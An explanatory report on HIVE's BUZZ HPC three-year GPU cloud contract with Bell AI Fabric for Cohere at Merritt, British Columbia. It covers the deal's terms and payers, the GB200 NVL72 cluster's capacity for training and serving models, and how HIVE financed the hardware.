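# The HIVE, Bell and Cohere GPU contract of June 2026: how it works and how to judge it

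## What was agreed, and between whom

The HIVE, Bell and Cohere contract is a three-year agreement to supply computing power for artificial intelligence (AI) from a data centre in Merritt, a small city in the interior of British Columbia. HIVE Digital Technologies, a bitcoin miner that also rents out computers for AI work, announced it on 18 June 2026. The company valued the contract at about $220 million in *HIVE's BUZZ HPC Closes USD $220 Million Sovereign AI GPU Contract* (2026) (amounts are in US dollars throughout). HIVE's subsidiary BUZZ HPC would install 2,304 Nvidia chips in Bell Canada's Merritt facility, and Cohere, a Canadian developer of AI models, would run its software on them. HIVE expected the system to go live between late 2026 and early 2027, a period that had begun by early December 2026.

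The chips are graphics processing units, or GPUs, which carry out many calculations in parallel. AI companies use them to build models from data (training) and to run the finished models to answer requests (inference). A company that needs thousands of GPUs can buy them or sign a GPU cloud contract, under which a supplier owns or finances the machines and provides working capacity for a fixed term. The customer avoids a very large purchase and most of the work of keeping the machines running. The supplier takes on both and has to earn back the cost of the hardware before newer chips make it much less valuable.

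The supplier also needs somewhere to put the machines. It can build its own data centre or use colocation, which means renting space, power, cooling and connections in someone else's. BUZZ HPC used colocation at Merritt. In March, three months before HIVE announced the contract, Bell said that BUZZ had secured 6.5 megawatts of gross capacity there, according to The Energy Mag's *HIVE Signs $220M AI Cloud Deal With Bell, Cohere* (2026). Of that, 5 megawatts was for the computing equipment itself.

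### The companies

HIVE dates from 2017 and has data centres in Canada, Sweden and Paraguay. Its shares trade in Toronto and on Nasdaq. Most of its revenue still comes from mining digital currency, which brought in $72.1 million of the $79.1 million total in the quarter to June 2026, according to Pulse 2.0's *HIVE Digital Technologies Reveals $110 Million Of Active And Contracted GPU Cloud*. Its wholly owned subsidiary BUZZ HPC (short for high-performance computing) rents out GPUs and earned $7.1 million that quarter. The contract is worth more than $70 million a year, about ten times what BUZZ earned in that one quarter.

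Bell Canada describes itself as the country's largest communications company, by revenue and customer connections combined. Its AI infrastructure business, Bell AI Fabric, sells data centre space, network connections, cloud services and cybersecurity to companies and governments. Cohere was founded in 2019 and has headquarters in Toronto and San Francisco. It builds language models and sells them mainly to organisations that care about where their data goes. It had raised about $1.6 billion from investors by June 2026.

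Hypertec, a Canadian server maker founded in 1984, is an original equipment manufacturer (OEM) partner of Nvidia, which means it builds and sells complete machines around Nvidia's chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs the GPUs and supplies the technology, but did not join the other companies in announcing the deal.

### From the chip to the user

The supply chain starts with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack design in which 72 GPUs work closely together. Hypertec procures and integrates the hardware, installs and commissions it at Merritt, and supports it afterwards. Bell called the cluster "Canadian-built". That fairly describes where Hypertec does its work, but neither Bell nor HIVE specified which manufacturing steps happen in Canada, and the GPUs come from Nvidia, an American company.

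BUZZ then provides what both companies call a "cloud" on top of the racks, meaning the software and staff that give a customer access to the machines, divide work among them and deal with faults. BUZZ sells several levels of service. A customer can take "bare metal", which is direct use of the machines with little of BUZZ's software in between, or managed services such as Slurm (which queues large computing jobs) and Kubernetes (which runs applications across many machines). Neither company disclosed which level Cohere will get. The choice affects how much of the daily work BUZZ does, and so how much of the fee it keeps.

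Bell provides the building and the network connections. Cohere runs its models on the cluster and sells access to businesses and public bodies, whose staff are the final users. HIVE and Bell both described these customers by type but did not name any.

Bell had already partnered with Cohere to provide AI services to government and enterprise customers, according to The Energy Mag. Bell may therefore both house the machines and help sell Cohere's products, which makes the money harder to trace than the equipment.

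### Two announcements, an hour apart

Bell published its account at 6:00 a.m. Eastern time on 18 June, and HIVE published its own at 7:00. The accounts agree on the basic division of labour but differ considerably in what they disclose.

Bell Canada's *Bell AI Fabric, Cohere, Hypertec and BUZZ HPC announce landmark deal* (2026) describes a collaboration among four companies. Bell did not give the price, length of term, number of GPUs or start date. Bell said more about the purpose, which includes research and development on AI models as well as serving customers. The announcement also included a supportive statement from Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for AI. Neither Bell nor HIVE mentioned federal money in the deal.

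Every commercial figure comes from HIVE: the $220 million, the three years, the 2,304 GPUs, the expected start and the annual revenue. Bell's announcement is therefore good confirmation that the project exists and that BUZZ, Hypertec and Cohere have the roles HIVE described, but it does not confirm the price. HIVE also said it would pay for the racks with part of the proceeds of a recent $115 million note issue.

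The most likely reason for the difference is the companies' size. The sum is small for Bell, but about $70 million a year would equal more than a fifth of HIVE's total revenue at the June quarter's rate, and HIVE's investors would want to know about it. The companies also listed different risks in their announcements. Bell Canada's included the performance of the computing infrastructure and demand from Canadian organisations. HIVE's included late equipment, changes in demand and "counterparty credit risk", the chance that whoever owes the money fails to pay. That phrase is common in such lists, so it doesn't indicate a particular worry about this customer, but it does raise the question of who the customer is.

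### Who signed, and who must pay

The headline of HIVE's release describes the contract as one "with Bell AI Fabric for Cohere Inc." In the body, HIVE wrote that BUZZ HPC "has executed a three-year GPU cloud contract", but did not name the other party in that sentence. "Executed" here means signed, which distinguishes the deal from a letter of intent, such as the non-binding one HIVE announced a week later for its site at Boden in Sweden.

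Bell may be BUZZ's customer. In that case, Bell would owe BUZZ the $220 million, about $6.1 million a month, and would supply the capacity to Cohere under a separate agreement. If Cohere stopped paying, Bell would still owe BUZZ the fee, unless the contract made Bell's payments depend on Cohere's. Bell would also be BUZZ's landlord, and the two might pay only the difference between the rent and the fee.

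Cohere may instead have signed directly with BUZZ. BUZZ would then collect from Cohere, pay Bell for the space and bear the whole risk that Cohere can't pay. In that case, "with Bell AI Fabric" would describe a partner in the project rather than the party that owes the money. A contract among all three is also possible, for example with Cohere paying and Bell guaranteeing part of the payments.

HIVE's wording suggests that its agreement is with Bell rather than Cohere. In August its chief executive, Aydin Kilic, spoke of an "agreement with Bell AI Fabric supporting Cohere", in a statement that Pulse 2.0 reproduced. HIVE had used nearly the same words two months earlier, so the phrasing is probably deliberate. Michel Richer, the president of Bell AI Fabric, also described Cohere as operating its models in Bell's infrastructure, with Hypertec and BUZZ enabling it. That fits an arrangement in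 which Cohere deals with Bell, which deals with BUZZ.

There is some evidence that Bell is not the sole payer. On 17 August HIVE Digital Technologies (2026) announced a separate GPU contract and described the unnamed customer as "investment-grade", meaning that rating agencies consider it fairly unlikely to default. HIVE had used the same label for the Swedish company at Boden, but made no such claim in June. A supplier would normally want its investors to know that a large telephone company was bound to pay the full amount, so the omission is a little odd if Bell is the sole payer. Press accounts do not settle the point. The Energy Mag's headline, for instance, puts Bell and Cohere side by side as if both were customers.

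Bell is the more likely counterparty, but the public record does not confirm this, and it is even less clear about who bears the loss if Cohere cannot pay. Valuing the contract as a promise from Bell therefore requires an assumption.

The remaining payments are no clearer. The table sets out each link in the chain.

| Payment | What the companies have disclosed |
|---|---|
| HIVE or BUZZ to Hypertec and Nvidia, for the racks | HIVE is funding the purchase; no price given in June |
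| BUZZ to Bell, for space, power and connections | Capacity of 6.5 megawatts; no rent or power price |
| Bell or Cohere to BUZZ, for GPU capacity | About $220 million over three years; payer not stated |
| Cohere to Bell, if Bell is reselling the capacity | Nothing |
| Final users to Cohere, directly or through Bell | Nothing |

The "landmark deal" is thus probably several contracts, including at least a hardware purchase, an arrangement for space and a GPU cloud contract. The $220 million is BUZZ's expected revenue from the GPU cloud contract alone. BUZZ must cover its costs at Merritt out of that revenue, so the figure is not the amount the partners are investing in Canadian AI.

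The contract itself does not appear to be public, and HIVE's June announcement left out some of its terms. HIVE labeled the announcement a "designated news release" for a prospectus, the document under which it sells shares to the public. In Canadian practice, a company uses this label when it judges that a release contains a material fact, and the release then counts as part of the prospectus. Investors can have legal claims over a misleading prospectus, so HIVE had more reason to be careful with these figures than it would have in ordinary publicity.

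HIVE's accounts should eventually help show who pays it under the contract. Accounting rules require a company to disclose when a single customer provides 10% or more of its revenue, and this contract would easily exceed that threshold at HIVE's present size. The rules do not require the company to name the customer, but a note on credit risk or on money owed by customers could show whether HIVE is exposed to Bell, a telephone company, or Cohere, a young AI developer. BCE, Bell's parent, could also answer the question by reporting a commitment to buy computing capacity.

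### Why $220 million became $225 million

HIVE reports the deal's value in two ways. Total contract value is all the revenue a supplier expects over the full term, and annual run-rate revenue (ARR) is a year's revenue at a stated rate. In June, HIVE put the total at about $220 million and the ARR at about $70 million. By August, the figures were about $225 million and $75 million, with the same 2,304 GPUs and the same three-year term. HIVE gave no reason for the change.

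The June figures of $220 million over three years and $70 million a year are slightly inconsistent, because three years at $70 million comes to only $210 million. The August figures of $225 million in total and $75 million a year are consistent.

Rounding can explain all four numbers without any change to the contract. If HIVE rounded to the nearest $10 million in June and to the nearest $5 million in August, a true value of at least $222.5 million but less than $225 million would have appeared as $220 million in June and $225 million in August. Spread over three years, that value would be between $74.2 million and $75 million a year, which rounds to $70 million by the June method and $75 million by the August one.

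The parties may instead have amended the contract, perhaps by adding storage or support. But a simple price rise is unlikely, because the total rose by 2.3% and the annual figure by 7.1%, and a higher flat fee over the same term would have raised both by the same percentage. It is sensible to treat the value as $220 million to $225 million and to draw no conclusion from the difference. HIVE was still using the higher annual figure on 17 August. Its contracted ARR was then $145 million, according to The Energy Mag's *HIVE Signs $350M AI Cloud Deal for NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. The new contract supplied $70 million of that, which leaves $75 million for the June one.

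ARR needs more care than total contract value because HIVE applies it both to machines that are earning money and to machines that are not yet running. The company's August figure of $110 million combined $35 million from live machines with $75 million from the June contract. The $35 million is also a projection. Pulse 2.0 explained that HIVE scales its current daily, weekly or quarterly revenue up to a year, and $97,000 a day times 365 is a little over $35 million. BUZZ's reported revenue for the June quarter was $7.1 million, or $28.4 million annualized. This gap shows that ARR and reported revenue are different measures, but it is not evidence of an error, because the business was growing quickly and a rate taken at the latest date will be higher than the quarter's average.

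HIVE also cited a pipeline of about $155 million, made up of three amounts that are not equally certain. It includes $35 million from working machines, $75 million from a signed contract for machines not yet switched on, and $45 million a year from the deal in the Swedish letter of intent, which nobody was yet bound to complete. The June contract counts as live revenue only when the customer starts paying for service. Until then it is a good reason to expect revenue, but HIVE warns that projected ARR can fall short because of cancellations, discounts or service downgrades.

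### The terms that decide how it works

How much of the $220 million BUZZ actually receives depends on clauses that the companies have mostly kept private.

| Term | Position for the June contract |
|---|---|
| Length | Three years |
| Quantity | 2,304 GPUs |
| Total price | About $220 million, later about $225 million |
| Start date | Expected late 2026 to early 2027; no contractual date disclosed |
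| Acceptance test | Not disclosed |
| Uptime guarantee | Not disclosed |
| Deposit | Not disclosed |
| Termination rights | Not disclosed |
| Renewal | Not disclosed |

The effect of a late start depends on how the contract defines its three-year term. If the term begins when service does, a delay postpones revenue without reducing the total. If the contract ends on a fixed date, each month of delay reduces total revenue by about $6.1 million. Customers often also ask for a deadline after which they can claim compensation or end the contract. HIVE expects a start in "late 2026 to early 2027", but did not say what happens if it starts later.

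Payment usually begins at acceptance, when the customer agrees that the cluster meets its specification. The two sides have to settle in advance how fast the GPUs must run, how quickly data must move between them and how many days they must work without a serious fault. They also have to decide whether the customer accepts the machines in batches or all at once. Acceptance in batches lets BUZZ earn money on working racks while engineers fix the rest. If the customer accepts only a complete cluster, a few bad racks can delay the whole fee.

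Once service is running, an uptime guarantee sets how much of the time it must be available. In a 30-day month, a 99% guarantee allows 7.2 hours of downtime and a 99.9% guarantee allows about 43 minutes. If the supplier misses the guarantee, it normally refunds part of the fee. The guarantee's practical value depends on how availability is measured. One failed machine barely lowers the average availability of 2,304 GPUs, but it can interrupt a training job that depends on all of them at once. The same fault can therefore lead to quite different refunds under a guarantee for each machine and a guarantee for the whole cluster.

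HIVE mentioned no deposit in June, but it disclosed one for its August contract, which is easy to confuse with the June deal. The August contract is worth $350 million over five years and covers 2,016 newer Nvidia GPUs in the same Bell facility at Merritt. The deposit was about $35 million, a tenth of the total, towards equipment that HIVE expected to cost $185 million. HIVE also keeps ownership of the infrastructure, according to w.media's *HIVE’s BUZZ HPC secures five-year, US$ 350 million AI infrastructure deal*. A tenth of the June contract would be $22 million. A deposit of that size would reduce the money HIVE has to find before the cluster earns anything, and it would give the customer something to lose by backing out. Since HIVE publicised the August deposit, there may well have been none in June, though HIVE has not said so.

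The headline value probably depends most on termination rights. Suppliers prefer "take-or-pay" terms, under which the customer owes the fee whether or not it uses the machines. With such a clause and a payer that can afford the fee, $220 million is close to a firm commitment. If the customer could leave without penalty after one year, only about $73 million would be firm and the rest would be a forecast. HIVE's warning about cancellations covers its whole GPU business, so it does not show that this customer has a right to cancel.

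When the term ends, BUZZ will have three-year-old GPUs and no guaranteed income from them unless the contract is renewed. An option to extend at a fixed price benefits whichever side holds it. If only the customer can use it, the customer will extend when the fixed price is below the market rate. If market rates have fallen below the fixed price, the customer will leave, and BUZZ will have to find another one for ageing hardware.

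## Choosing the hardware: what 2,304 GPUs can do

BUZZ's 2,304 GPUs will come in 32 identical GB200 NVL72 racks of 72 GPUs each. According to The Energy Mag, HIVE said it would connect the racks with Nvidia's Quantum InfiniBand network and build them to Nvidia's reference architecture, a published standard design. The design limits how large a model Cohere can run on the cluster, how fast that model can answer and how quickly Cohere could train a new one.

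### Inside a rack

The basic unit is a "superchip", which joins two Blackwell GPUs to one Grace processor. Grace is a central processing unit (CPU), the general-purpose kind of chip found in any computer. It runs the operating system and prepares data, while the GPUs do most of the arithmetic. Each tray holds two superchips and each rack holds 18 trays, according to the *Hardware* chapter of Nvidia's user guide for the system, so a rack has 72 GPUs and 36 Grace processors. Liquid cools the GPUs and CPUs, fans cool the rest, and the rack draws about 120 kilowatts.

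Nvidia lists 13.4 terabytes of GPU memory per rack, or about 186 gigabytes for each GPU. A model can run at full speed only if its parameters, the learned numbers that define it, fit in this memory. Each GPU can read its memory at 8 terabytes a second, and this rate often limits a language model more than the speed of arithmetic does. The rack's Grace processors have another 17 terabytes of slower memory for data that the GPUs don't need immediately.

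A large model has to be split across several GPUs, which then exchange partial results many times for each word they produce. In a GB200 rack, they do this over NVLink, Nvidia's short-range connection between GPUs. Each GPU has one link to each of the rack's 18 NVLink switch chips, so data can get from any GPU to any other through a single switch. Each GPU can send 900 gigabytes a second and receive as much at the same time.

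Traffic between racks uses InfiniBand, a network common in supercomputers. In the reference architecture, Nvidia (2025) gives each GPU one InfiniBand port of 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) a second. A GPU can thus send data 18 times faster to one in its own rack than to one in another rack. Engineers try to keep the most frequent exchanges inside a rack and use InfiniBand for those that are less urgent.

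### From one rack to 32

Nvidia's standard design groups eight racks into a "scalable unit" of 576 GPUs, so four units make 2,304. Nvidia's table of network parts has a row for 2,304 GPUs, which lists 128 "leaf" switches to connect directly to the racks, 96 "spine" switches to connect the leaves, and 36 "core" switches to connect the four units. The network is "non-blocking", meaning it has enough capacity for every GPU to send data at full speed at once.

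There are therefore probably practical reasons for the number 2,304. Nvidia advises buyers of a partial unit to install the network for a full one and leave some of it unused, so buying whole units avoids that waste. Each unit also needs 1.2 megawatts, so four use 4.8 of the 5 megawatts that BUZZ secured for computing equipment at Merritt, which leaves too little for a fifth.

The parts list may not match the actual cluster. It describes Nvidia's own DGX version of the system, but Hypertec is supplying this one, and HIVE didn't specify the speed of the InfiniBand network. Nvidia also says the design is fully tested up to two units and tells customers who want four or more to contact its representatives. A cluster of this size is a normal order, but it still needs some custom engineering.

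Training also depends on fast storage. During a long run, engineers regularly save a copy of the model's state, called a checkpoint, so that a fault doesn't destroy weeks of work. A checkpoint can be terabytes in size, and training usually stops while the system writes it. For four units, Nvidia suggests storage that can write at least 80 gigabytes a second, and 250 for heavier uses. At 80 gigabytes a second, a two-terabyte checkpoint takes 25 seconds to write. At a tenth of that speed, it would take more than four minutes, with all 2,304 GPUs idle.

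### Why linked racks instead of ordinary servers

BUZZ could have bought the same generation of GPU in ordinary eight-GPU servers, such as Nvidia's DGX B200. By Nvidia's figures, the DGX B200 has 1,440 gigabytes of GPU memory, or 180 gigabytes per GPU, which is almost the same as in the GB200. NVLink is equally fast in both, but in the DGX B200 it connects only eight GPUs.

| | DGX B200 server | GB200 NVL72 rack | GB300 NVL72 rack |
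|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs joined by NVLink | 8 | 72 | 72 |
| GPU memory they share | 1.4 TB | 13.4 TB | 20 TB |
| Total NVLink bandwidth | 14.4 TB/s | 130 TB/s | 130 TB/s |
| Units needed for 2,304 GPUs | 288 | 32 | 32 |

The larger group helps most with very large models. A model with a trillion parameters needs two terabytes of memory if each parameter is a 16-bit number. That is too much for one eight-GPU server, so the model would have to run across two and send some of its traffic over the slower network. The same model would fill only about 15% of a GB200 rack's memory.

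Many of the largest models are also "mixtures of experts", which contain many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). This saves arithmetic, but the experts needed for one token may be on different GPUs, so the GPUs exchange data constantly. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, attributes the GB200 rack's lead in serving these models to NVLink, which lets operators spread the experts over dozens of GPUs without using InfiniBand.

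The size of the advantage is harder to estimate. Nvidia advertises answers 30 times faster from trillion-parameter models, but that figure is a projection and compares the GB200 with servers built on the older H100. SemiAnalysis measured a gap of up to 55 times, also against the H100. Both figures combine the benefits of using a newer chip and linking 72 of them. BUZZ's real alternative in 2026 was a Blackwell server, and the advantage over that must be a good deal smaller.

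Linked racks also have drawbacks. They need liquid cooling, which many older data centres lack. The Grace processor uses the Arm design, while the DGX B200 has Intel processors, so Cohere or BUZZ may have to rebuild some software. A buyer who only wants to run small models pays for connections that those models will hardly use.

### Why GB200 and not the newer GB300

The GB300 NVL72 was already on the market when HIVE announced the contract. GamesBeat's *Nvidia Blackwell Ultra sets reasoning records in MLPerf debut* covered its first results, published in September 2025, on the industry benchmark MLPerf. HIVE therefore chose an older system, and its likely reasons have to be inferred from the differences between the two systems.

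The GB300 differs little from the GB200 for training. Nvidia lists the same speed for both in 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic, the usual formats for training. The GB300 is better at running finished models. Each GPU has 278 usable gigabytes of memory, up from 186, and does 4-bit arithmetic 50% faster, according to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*. In the MLPerf test, the GB300 produced up to 1.4 times as much output as the GB200 when running DeepSeek-R1, a large Chinese mixture-of-experts model. The extra memory also helps with long documents and many simultaneous users, because the system has to store working data for every conversation in progress.

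The GB300's power draw may have counted against it. Its GPUs are rated at 1,400 watts each, about 200 more than the GB200's. Across 2,304 GPUs, that adds roughly 0.46 megawatts, which would raise the reference design's draw from 4.8 megawatts to nearly 5.3, more than the 5 megawatts available. BUZZ would have had to buy fewer GPUs or secure more power.

Price and delivery may also explain the choice of the GB200. Suppliers usually discount a system once its successor is on sale, and a buyer can often get it sooner. Both would have mattered to HIVE, which was paying from its recent note issue and expected a start within about nine months. However, older hardware is likely to lose its rental value sooner. HIVE chose newer GPUs for its August contract in the same building, which suggests that it had no general preference for the GB200 and was fitting this order to a budget, a date or a customer's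 request.

### How large a model could Cohere train?

Developers measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Estimating how long a run would last at Merritt also requires the speed of each GPU and the share of that speed the cluster achieves in practice.

Nvidia's main specification lists 360 petaflops per rack for 16-bit arithmetic (a petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations a second). That figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips some of the work because many of the numbers are zero. Training rarely allows this. The ordinary, or "dense", speed is half as high, at 180 petaflops per rack or 2.5 per GPU. Nvidia lists both sparse and dense speeds for 8-bit arithmetic, with the same two-to-one ratio, and SemiAnalysis also gives 2.5 petaflops per GPU for dense 16-bit work.

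No cluster reaches its full speed, because GPUs spend time waiting for data, for each other and for repairs. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, assumed that developers achieve 15% to 35% of it in the main phase of training, in estimates based on an older Nvidia chip. At the top of that range, the calculation for Merritt is:

2,304 GPUs × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second × 0.35 ≈ 2.0 × 10¹⁸ operations a second

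A run of 10²⁵ operations would then take about 57 days, and one of 10²⁶ about 574 days. At 15%, the smaller run would take 134 days and the larger more than three and a half years. Training in 8-bit arithmetic could nearly halve these times, because the GPUs are twice as fast in that format, but keeping the results accurate takes more care.

The next table applies the 35% figure to well-known models. The computing estimates for the first three models in the table come from Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Epoch AI put Grok 4 at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, the largest training run it knew of in mid-2026.

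| Model | Developer and year | Estimated operations | Time on the Merritt cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI, 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 4 months |
| Llama 3.1-405B | Meta, 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 7 months |
| Grok-3 | xAI, 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 7.2 years |
| Grok 4 | xAI, 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 7.9 years |

If Cohere used the cluster only for training throughout the three-year contract, it would perform about 1.9 × 10²⁶ operations, less than 40% of what Grok 4's training took. The practical limit is lower. Epoch AI argues that training for more than about nine months rarely makes economic sense, since a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods and still finish ahead. Nine months at Merritt would yield about 4.8 × 10²⁵ operations, a little over twice GPT-4's total.

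Leading developers have already passed that level. The first model that Epoch AI estimated at more than 10²⁶ operations was Grok-3, in February 2025, and the group's trend implied about 30 such models by the start of 2027. Most developers of the strongest 2026 models have not published their figures, but informal estimates are around 10²⁷. A training run of that size would take the Merritt cluster almost 16 years.

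Cohere does not need to match those runs to make useful products. Its Command A, released in March 2025, has 111 billion parameters. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token of text. Training a model of that size on 10 trillion tokens (an assumption, not a figure from Cohere) would therefore take about 6.7 × 10²⁴ operations, or 38 days on the whole cluster. More computing also doesn't guarantee a better model. Grok 4 was trained on more data than any earlier model, yet testers did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Some observers thought xAI lacked the improved methods its competitors had.

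Cohere also has to share the machines between training and serving customers, both of which Bell's announcement mentioned. With half the cluster, the 38-day training run would take 76 days. A more natural use is adapting existing models, for instance by training them further on a customer's documents or by reinforcement learning, in which a model is trained using scores for its attempts at tasks. These jobs are usually much smaller than training a large model from scratch and can run on a few racks at a time.

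### What the cluster could serve

Command A is also a convenient example for inference, because Cohere has published its size. Stored as 16-bit numbers, its 111 billion parameters take up 222 gigabytes. Each GPU has 186 gigabytes of memory, so a copy needs two GPUs, and a rack can hold 36 copies. Many operators store parameters as 8-bit numbers instead, usually with little loss of quality. The model then takes up 111 gigabytes and fits on one GPU, with about 75 gigabytes left for the text of conversations in progress. At that size, a rack can hold 72 copies, and the cluster can hold 2,304.

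Each copy's response speed depends mostly on how fast the GPU can read its memory. Command A is a "dense" model, which uses all its parameters for every token, so the GPU has to read all 111 gigabytes of them to produce each token. At 8 terabytes a second this takes about 14 milliseconds, which limits a single user to about 72 tokens a second. Operators increase total output by handling many users together, because one reading of the parameters can serve all of them, though each user may wait longer.

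An operator can also divide the model among more GPUs, so that each reads only a part. Eight GPUs would cut the reading time to under 2 milliseconds and raise the limit to almost 580 tokens a second. The real speed would be lower because the GPUs have to exchange results, though NVLink speeds up the exchange. Each copy of the model would also occupy eight GPUs, so the operator could run fewer copies.

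The cluster's total output can be estimated from the operations needed to produce a token, which are about two per parameter, or 222 billion for Command A. Epoch AI assumed that reinforcement learning achieves only 5% to 20% of a chip's peak speed because so much of it consists of running the model (inference), so the same range is a reasonable guess for inference alone. At a peak of 5 petaflops with 8-bit arithmetic, each GPU would produce between 1,100 and 4,500 tokens a second, a rack about 80,000 to 320,000, and the whole cluster 2.6 million to 10 million.

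A rough check comes from Nvidia's published benchmark, which reached up to 60,000 tokens a second per GPU running OpenAI's gpt-oss on the B200. The larger version of gpt-oss has 117 billion parameters but uses only about 5 billion of them for each token, while Command A uses all 111 billion. Adjusting for that difference gives about 2,800 tokens a second per GPU for Command A, or half that after allowing for the faster 4-bit format in which gpt-oss runs. Both results fall within the estimated range. They are calculations, not measurements of Command A on a GB200, and could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

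At these rates, the cluster could generate between 4,000 and 15,000 answers of 500 words every second. Actual output would be well below that, because the GPUs must also process users' questions and documents, which are often longer than the answers, and because demand falls at night. But even the low figure is a lot of capacity for a company that sells mainly to businesses and governments. If Cohere used the cluster only to serve a model like Command A, it would have more trouble finding enough customers to fill the cluster than serving them.

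Command A fits on one or two GPUs, so ordinary eight-GPU servers would run it nearly as well as GB200 racks, and most of the racks' NVLink network would go unused. The GB200 makes more sense if Cohere plans to run much larger models, especially mixtures of experts, or wants very fast answers. It also makes sense for BUZZ, which will need to rent the machines to someone else if Cohere leaves after three years.

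### Against the largest data centres

By the standards of the leading AI companies, the cluster is very small. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, first in November, with about 1,037 megawatts for computing equipment. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee had about 946 and OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, about 824. New Carlisle has roughly 200 times the 5 megawatts that BUZZ secured at Merritt. Epoch expects about 80% of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, but no plausible error would make the gap small. The ranking mostly leaves out sites planned for less than about 100 megawatts.

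Power is an imperfect measure because some chips do more work per watt than others. Epoch also compares sites in "H100-equivalents". *Largest AI Data Center* describes the method, which divides a chip's 8-bit speed by that of an H100. A GB200 GPU counts as about 2.5 H100s, so the Merritt cluster comes to about 5,800. Epoch projected that Colossus 2 would reach about 1.1 million in July 2026, some 190 times as many. Developers and cloud companies had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, about 3,500 times as many as Merritt has.

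This measure probably undervalues the GB200 for inference because it ignores memory and the links between chips. In November 2026, Epoch introduced an index that includes both, listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. But using that index would not close a gap of this size, because the largest sites also use recent chips with fast connections.

The cluster looks more substantial within Canada, though public figures are patchy and often describe plans. Glenn Lockwood's notes on the supercomputing industry list a small cluster of 128 servers at Denvr, a Canadian GPU cloud company. If each has the usual eight GPUs, that is 1,024, less than half the number at Merritt. Hypertec has spoken of reserving "up to" 50,000 GPUs for Canadian AI, almost 22 times Merritt's 2,304, but that is the most it might reserve, not the size of a working system. HIVE's August contract would add 2,016 GPUs at Merritt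 and bring the total there to 4,320.

Cohere also planned to build a multibillion-dollar data centre in Canada with CoreWeave, an American GPU cloud company, and the federal government committed up to C$240 million towards it. That site would be far bigger than the Merritt cluster and better suited to Cohere's largest training runs.

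## Financing the cluster

BUZZ has to pay for the machines months before it earns anything from them. A buyer of this much hardware typically pays a deposit with the order and most of the rest around delivery. Engineers then have to install and test the racks before the customer accepts them and starts paying. The fee is then about $6.25 million a month, so even with no running costs, BUZZ would need more than two years to recover the purchase price. HIVE has to cover this gap with its own money or outside funding.

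### What the cluster costs

When HIVE announced a loan for the purchase in October, it put the cost at $165 million, Sterling reported in *HIVE's BUZZ HPC Borrows $129 Million Against a $225 Million AI Contract* (2026). That is about $5.2 million per rack, or $71,600 per GPU. The newer GPUs for HIVE's August contract cost about $92,000 each, which supports the idea that price was one reason for choosing the GB200.

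A summary of HIVE's results call in June gave a slightly different figure of about 170 million per cluster, with 80% of it borrowed. It marked the amount as Canadian dollars, which is almost certainly wrong. Quartr's *HIVE Digital Technologies (HIVE) Q4 2026 earnings summary* (2026) also confuses the two currencies, listing the April notes as both C$115 million and US$115 million, and HIVE's annual loss as C$148 million. HIVE sold the notes in US dollars and reported the loss as US$148.4 million. In US dollars, 170 million is close to the later figure of $165 million, while C$170 million would be far below it.

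It is less clear what the $165 million includes. HIVE explained in October that the contract's value had risen from $220 million to $225 million because the first figure covered only GPU computing, while the second adds connectivity and storage. BUZZ therefore has to provide storage as well as GPUs, and its total spending could exceed $165 million if that figure covers only the racks.

### What each source of money costs the owners

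HIVE could draw on five main sources, and each one affects its existing shareholders differently.

| Source | Cost to existing shareholders |
|---|---|
| Cash | No interest or new shares, but a smaller reserve for bad months |
| New shares | A permanently smaller part of the company |
| Exchangeable notes | Little or no interest, but new shares if the price rises and a large repayment if it doesn't |
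| Equipment loan | Interest, and a lender with first claim on the machines |
| Customer deposit | Usually no interest, but BUZZ may have to refund it if it fails to deliver |

HIVE could not have financed the cluster with cash alone at the start of 2026. It held only $14.1 million in cash and 481 bitcoins at the end of December 2025, according to Quartr's *HIVE Digital Technologies (HIVE) Q3 2026 earnings summary* (2026).

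Selling shares would have been simple but expensive. Google listed 267.4 million HIVE shares outstanding in early June. At about $3.97 a share, Parameter's price for just before the contract announcement, raising $165 million would have taken 42 million new shares, an increase of 16%. By 9 November the price had fallen to $1.81, according to Basis Desk's *HIVE Q3 Bitcoin Revenue Drops to $76M Despite 49% Output Rise* (2026). At that price HIVE would have needed 91 million new shares, and a 1% owner's stake would have shrunk to about 0.75%.

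HIVE financed the Cohere cluster with exchangeable notes and an equipment loan. It disclosed no deposit, though one would probably have been the cheapest source of funding.

### The exchangeable notes

An exchangeable note is a loan that its holder may swap for shares on set terms. HIVE sold $115 million of them in April through a subsidiary in Bermuda. HIVE Digital Technologies' *HIVE Digital Announces Closing of Private Offering of US$115 Million* (2026) sets out the terms. The notes pay no interest and mature on 15 April 2031. Holders can exchange each $1,000 of notes for about 389.5 shares, or $2.57 a share, which is 17.5% above the last trading price of $2.185 when HIVE set the terms. They can exchange only under certain conditions before January 2031, and freely from then on. HIVE can settle an exchange in shares, cash or a mixture.

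If every noteholder took shares, HIVE would issue about 44.8 million, or 17% of the number outstanding in early June. Raising the same $115 million by selling shares at $2.185 would have required issuing 52.6 million. The notes therefore dilute existing shareholders somewhat less than a direct sale would have, and they delay any new shares for several years.

The borrowing has a cost even at 0% interest. BUZZ later borrowed at 9%, and at that rate a promise to pay $115 million in five years is worth about $75 million at the outset. Buyers paid the full $115 million because they also got the right to exchange the notes for shares, so that right was worth roughly $40 million to them. Existing shareholders bear the cost if the share price rises.

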